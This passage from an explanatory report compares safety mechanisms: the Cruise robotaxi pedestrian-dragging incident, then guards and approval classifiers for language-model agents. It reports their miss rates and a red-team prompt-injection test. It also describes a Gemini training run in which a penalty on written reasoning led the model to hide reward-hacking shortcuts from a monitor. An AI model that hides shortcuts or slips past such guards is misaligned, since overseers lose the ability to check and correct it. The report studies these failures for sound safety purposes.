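The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's report, judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It also found that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Koopman argues that the collision in the next lane should already have counted as a warning. The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could cross, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them.

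The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision module determined whether the car pulled out of traffic or stayed put, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the module misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision, so it directed the car to pull over.

Exponent traced the error to the woman's estimated position, which no longer matched where she was. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. Her legs stayed visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The map also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane, so the car kept looking for a place to stop even though it was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end.

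A check unrelated to pedestrians finally stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the system reacted to the mismatch. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors helped because, unlike the collision module, they did not depend on the mistaken estimate of her position.

Pulling over is often sensible, because a stopped car can block an ambulance or get hit from behind. Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. If this conjecture is right, a nuisance, in this case stationary cars, again led to a weaker safety measure. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. Blocking traffic for a few seconds is a minor inconvenience on a 25 mph city street, but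 the choice would be harder on a motorway.

Cruise changed the collision module and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

### What each system could sense and do

| | F-16 | Uber test car | Cruise robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final control in the emergency | Autopilot, briefly | Human operator | The car's software |
| Information about the danger | Stored terrain map and the jet's own motion | Lidar, radar and cameras | Lidar and cameras, with a poor view close to the car |
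| Permitted response | Full recovery, at the last moment | Limited braking after a pause, and only if it would prevent the crash | Hard braking, then staying put or pulling over |
| Main weakness | Dangers missing from the map | Late recognition and restricted braking | Wrong judgement of what had happened |

Giving the automatic system final control worked in the F-16 but caused serious injury in San Francisco, so control alone doesn't explain the results. The jet has one fallback manoeuvre, a climb, which works in nearly every approach to the ground. The robotaxi had to choose between two manoeuvres, and the right one depended on where the woman was. It had to make that choice when its sensors were least able to locate her.

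The F-16 also has the poorest information about its surroundings, because it needs no extra sensors and relies on a map that can be out of date. But a map of the mountains gives it almost all the information it needs. Uber's car had far more sensors and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, early enough to stop, but it failed to work out where she was going.

Skoog's first requirement, to act only when reasonably certain of not making things worse, would have applied well to the Cruise car's second movement, because the car had just hit something it couldn't locate. It is less clear how the requirement applies to braking in Tempe, because a needless emergency stop at 44 mph can also hurt people. That risk is a reason to improve the detection of emergencies, as the F-16's engineers did, before restricting the response to them.

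### What accident reports show about rates

An accident investigation can establish what each component did and in what order, and sometimes what would have changed the result. It provides much less information about how often a system fails, because it starts from a failure.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if none of those trips had ended in a death, the record would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fatal crash on as many as one trip in 17,000. Those trips also had human operators who could intervene, and much of the time there were two, so the record can't show how safe the software would have been by itself.

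The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The test cars may have braked in ways other drivers didn't expect, but human-driven cars get hit from behind as well. We can't tell whether the braking was a cause without knowing the distance driven and comparing the test cars with ordinary cars on the same roads.

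The F-16's record has the opposite bias because it is a count of successes. To turn 11 saved aircraft into a rate, one would need the number of flights, crashes that still happened and needless climbs. Counting an aircraft as saved also requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious and harder if the pilot was about to pull up.

Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles, so at that rate it should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. Having one was unlucky but quite possible. One collision in 5 million miles is compatible with any rate from about one per million miles to one per 200 million, so the crash doesn't show whether the estimate was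 right.

Sources differ on the number of injuries. The law firm's report for Cruise describes the October crash as the company's first pedestrian injury. *ODI Resume* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, among 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. The two counts may cover different periods or use different definitions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned show the company in the best possible light. This caution matters more for the reports' judgements, such as what a reasonable driver would have done, than for timings taken from the car's own data.

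## Language-model agents with a separate guard

In coding assistants and web agents, a language model reads the user's request and proposes actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. In the two-part design, the language model is the task policy, and a separate guard allows or refuses each proposed action. The guard's rules usually start out in ordinary language, in a company handbook, a project's instructions or the user's own request.

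### From a handbook to logical rules

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, built a guard for agents that use websites. It prepares its rules in four steps:

1. A language model picks out individual policies from the written documents, with the definitions and conditions that go with each.
2. It translates each policy into rules in temporal logic, built from statements that are either true or false.
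3. It rewrites vague rules, splits compound ones and merges duplicates. People can then correct the result.
4. The system groups the rules by the action they concern and learns a weight for each one from labelled examples.

For instance, the handbook of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, forbids deleting confidential information without authorization. The rule becomes:

(data is confidential and user is not authorized) → do not delete

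When the agent proposes a deletion, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deleting. It searches the page and the agent's earlier steps for evidence, marks each statement true or false, and runs a program that checks the logic. The logical check is exact, but its inputs can be wrong because language models and classifiers judge whether the data is confidential. Arkin's governor had the same weakness when it relied on the robot's own identification of a target.

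A broken rule doesn't always lead to a refusal. ShieldAgent calculates how probable the situation is with the action and without it, where situations that satisfy more heavily weighted rules count as more probable. It allows the action if the first probability minus the second is above a threshold. If the action breaks one rule of weight θ and makes no difference to the others, the result is

(1 − e^θ) / (1 + e^θ)

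which is −0.76 for a weight of 2 and −0.05 for a weight of 0.1. With a threshold of −0.1, the guard blocks the first action and allows the second. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all absolutely would block many harmless actions. The price is that a real violation can pass if training gave its rule a low weight.

The guard was tested on about 3,100 recorded runs of a web agent. In half of them, the agent broke a policy after an attack on the agent or on the website. The table averages the results across the two kinds of attack.

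| Guard | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model given the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| Language model checking every rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

ShieldAgent is clearly the best of the four, but if half the runs were safe, these figures imply that it still passed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

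The guard performed less well with a live agent, where it checked each step and explained any violations it found. On GitLab tasks that the agent completed, the share that complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a policy. On a map website, compliance rose from 67.9% to 80.5%.

### Rules in the operating system

A proposed action may reveal little about its effects. For example, a request to run a program doesn't list the files the program will change or the computers it will contact. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the guard in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access, program start and network connection.

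An agent reads the written instructions and the project, then rewrites the instructions as rules in a small formal language. A compiler turns these rules into checks that run in the kernel. For the instruction "run tests before committing", where committing means recording changes in the project's history, the agent has to find out which command runs the tests. The rule then blocks a commit unless that command has succeeded since the source code last changed. The kernel keeps track of these events, much as the water tank's shield counted the seconds since the valve moved.

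Other rules track where information goes. When a program reads a file of passwords, ActPlane labels the program, and the label spreads to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can then forbid any program with that label from connecting to the internet. Depending on the rule, ActPlane sends the agent a reminder, blocks the operation or shuts down the program responsible. The agent can add restrictions while it runs but can't remove or weaken rules loaded before it started, a protection that subsumption lacks.

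Explaining a refusal can make an agent much more likely to comply. In a test with 114 rule violations, ActPlane detected about three quarters of them with or without explanations, but the agent went on to comply in 86 cases when it received an explanation, compared with 27 when it received only a generic error. However, the version with explanations also disrupted 18 of 76 permitted runs, compared with one for the version without. Most of these mistakes came from rules that were too broad, and the agent may have obeyed explanations that were wrong.

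### Why rules miss cases

Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. Before each task, another agent wrote rules from the task description alone. Without a guard, the task agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of them and missed it in the other 28 because no rule was triggered. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had done safely without it.

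In some of the missed tasks, the harm was in the wording of a message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane isn't designed to judge. In others, the harm happened inside a separate service, where the guard couldn't observe it. More generally, a rule prevents a harm only if the rule's author anticipated it, the guard can detect it, and the event fits the rule's definition. Broader definitions catch more harm but also block more legitimate work.

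Agents can improve their rules by learning from failures. In the test with 114 violations, the agent that wrote the rules revised them after seeing the 28 cases ActPlane had failed to correct, and the new rules resolved 26 of them. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about new cases, because the revised rules were tested on the same cases that prompted the revision.

A shield can guarantee that its rule is followed because it has a model of everything the environment might do. Nobody has such a model for a working computer connected to the internet. ShieldAgent and ActPlane can check an action against what has happened so far, but they don't work out which later situations would leave no safe option. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup to free up space and then upgrades a database. The rules might allow both steps, but if the upgrade fails, there is no copy left to restore.

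Writing policies in ordinary language adds another source of error. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,127 policies that a computer could in principle check by monitoring commands, files and connections. Only 26.4% of these contained everything needed to check them. The rest depended on the project or the current task. For example, "do not update dependencies without approval" requires someone to decide what counts as approval. ActPlane can guarantee that the kernel checks every monitored event, but not that the rule matches what the person meant.

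Refusing an action is usually safer in software than in a moving car, because the agent can leave a file unchanged while it asks for permission. But stopping a program halfway through changing a database could leave the data in a worse state than either finishing or never starting.

### A second model that approves actions

Some guards use a second language model instead of formal rules to judge an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these approval decisions in the user's place. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, which may contain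 hostile instructions.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first flagged.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

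The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. In the 52 real cases, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

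After a refusal, the agent has to look for a safer approach. If the guard refuses three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, a person makes the decision instead. This limit keeps the agent from proposing refused actions forever.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The company also showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during coding work. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, only about 5% refused.

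The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But the decline during a session fits the research on monitoring automation that the NTSB cited after the Tempe crash. The classifier, like the F-16's collision system, interrupts so seldom that users have little reason to turn it off. For important production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions.

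OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The reviewer is meant to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords and destroying data irreversibly. In the paper's illustration, based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The reviewer examines the other 720, approves 713 and refuses 7. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

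Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate because training a model to complete tasks pressures it to treat an approval check as an obstacle. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes in artificial tests, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, because people approve things readily. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it isn't meant to catch a model that strategically hides its intentions.

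An outside test commissioned by Anthropic helps separate the guard's effect from the agent's own resistance to attacks. The testers planted hostile instructions in material that the agents would read. With the classifier on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But without any added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. Attacks on an OpenAI model in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. This is better evidence that a guard can help, although full access also removes the sandbox, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

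### Training against a monitor

Both companies suggest combining these guards with a monitor that reads the reasoning the model writes while working on a problem. Such a monitor may detect a harmful plan even when each action looks harmless. The need for one may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

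But the reasoning is useful to a monitor only while it reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

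The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

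The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training favoured the second. This resembles the Road Runner exploit and the policy incentive that Langlois and Everitt describe. But in Google's run, the penalty also made the remaining evidence less reliable, so a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved.

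Training with the filter helped Wu and colleagues' racing robots because it acted on their movements, so the robots adapted mostly by moving more safely. A penalty on written reasoning acts on the model's description of its behaviour and can leave the behaviour itself unchanged. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can then still use the reasoning to check other training methods, but they have to correct the shortcuts some other way, such as by improving the tests that score the model's work.

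*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward can make agents both more capable and better behaved when the training pressure is light. Developers can't tell from the monitor alone when the pressure has become too strong, because it reports fewer problems either way. They also need a separate measure of what the model did, such as the signs of shortcuts that Google counted in the solutions.
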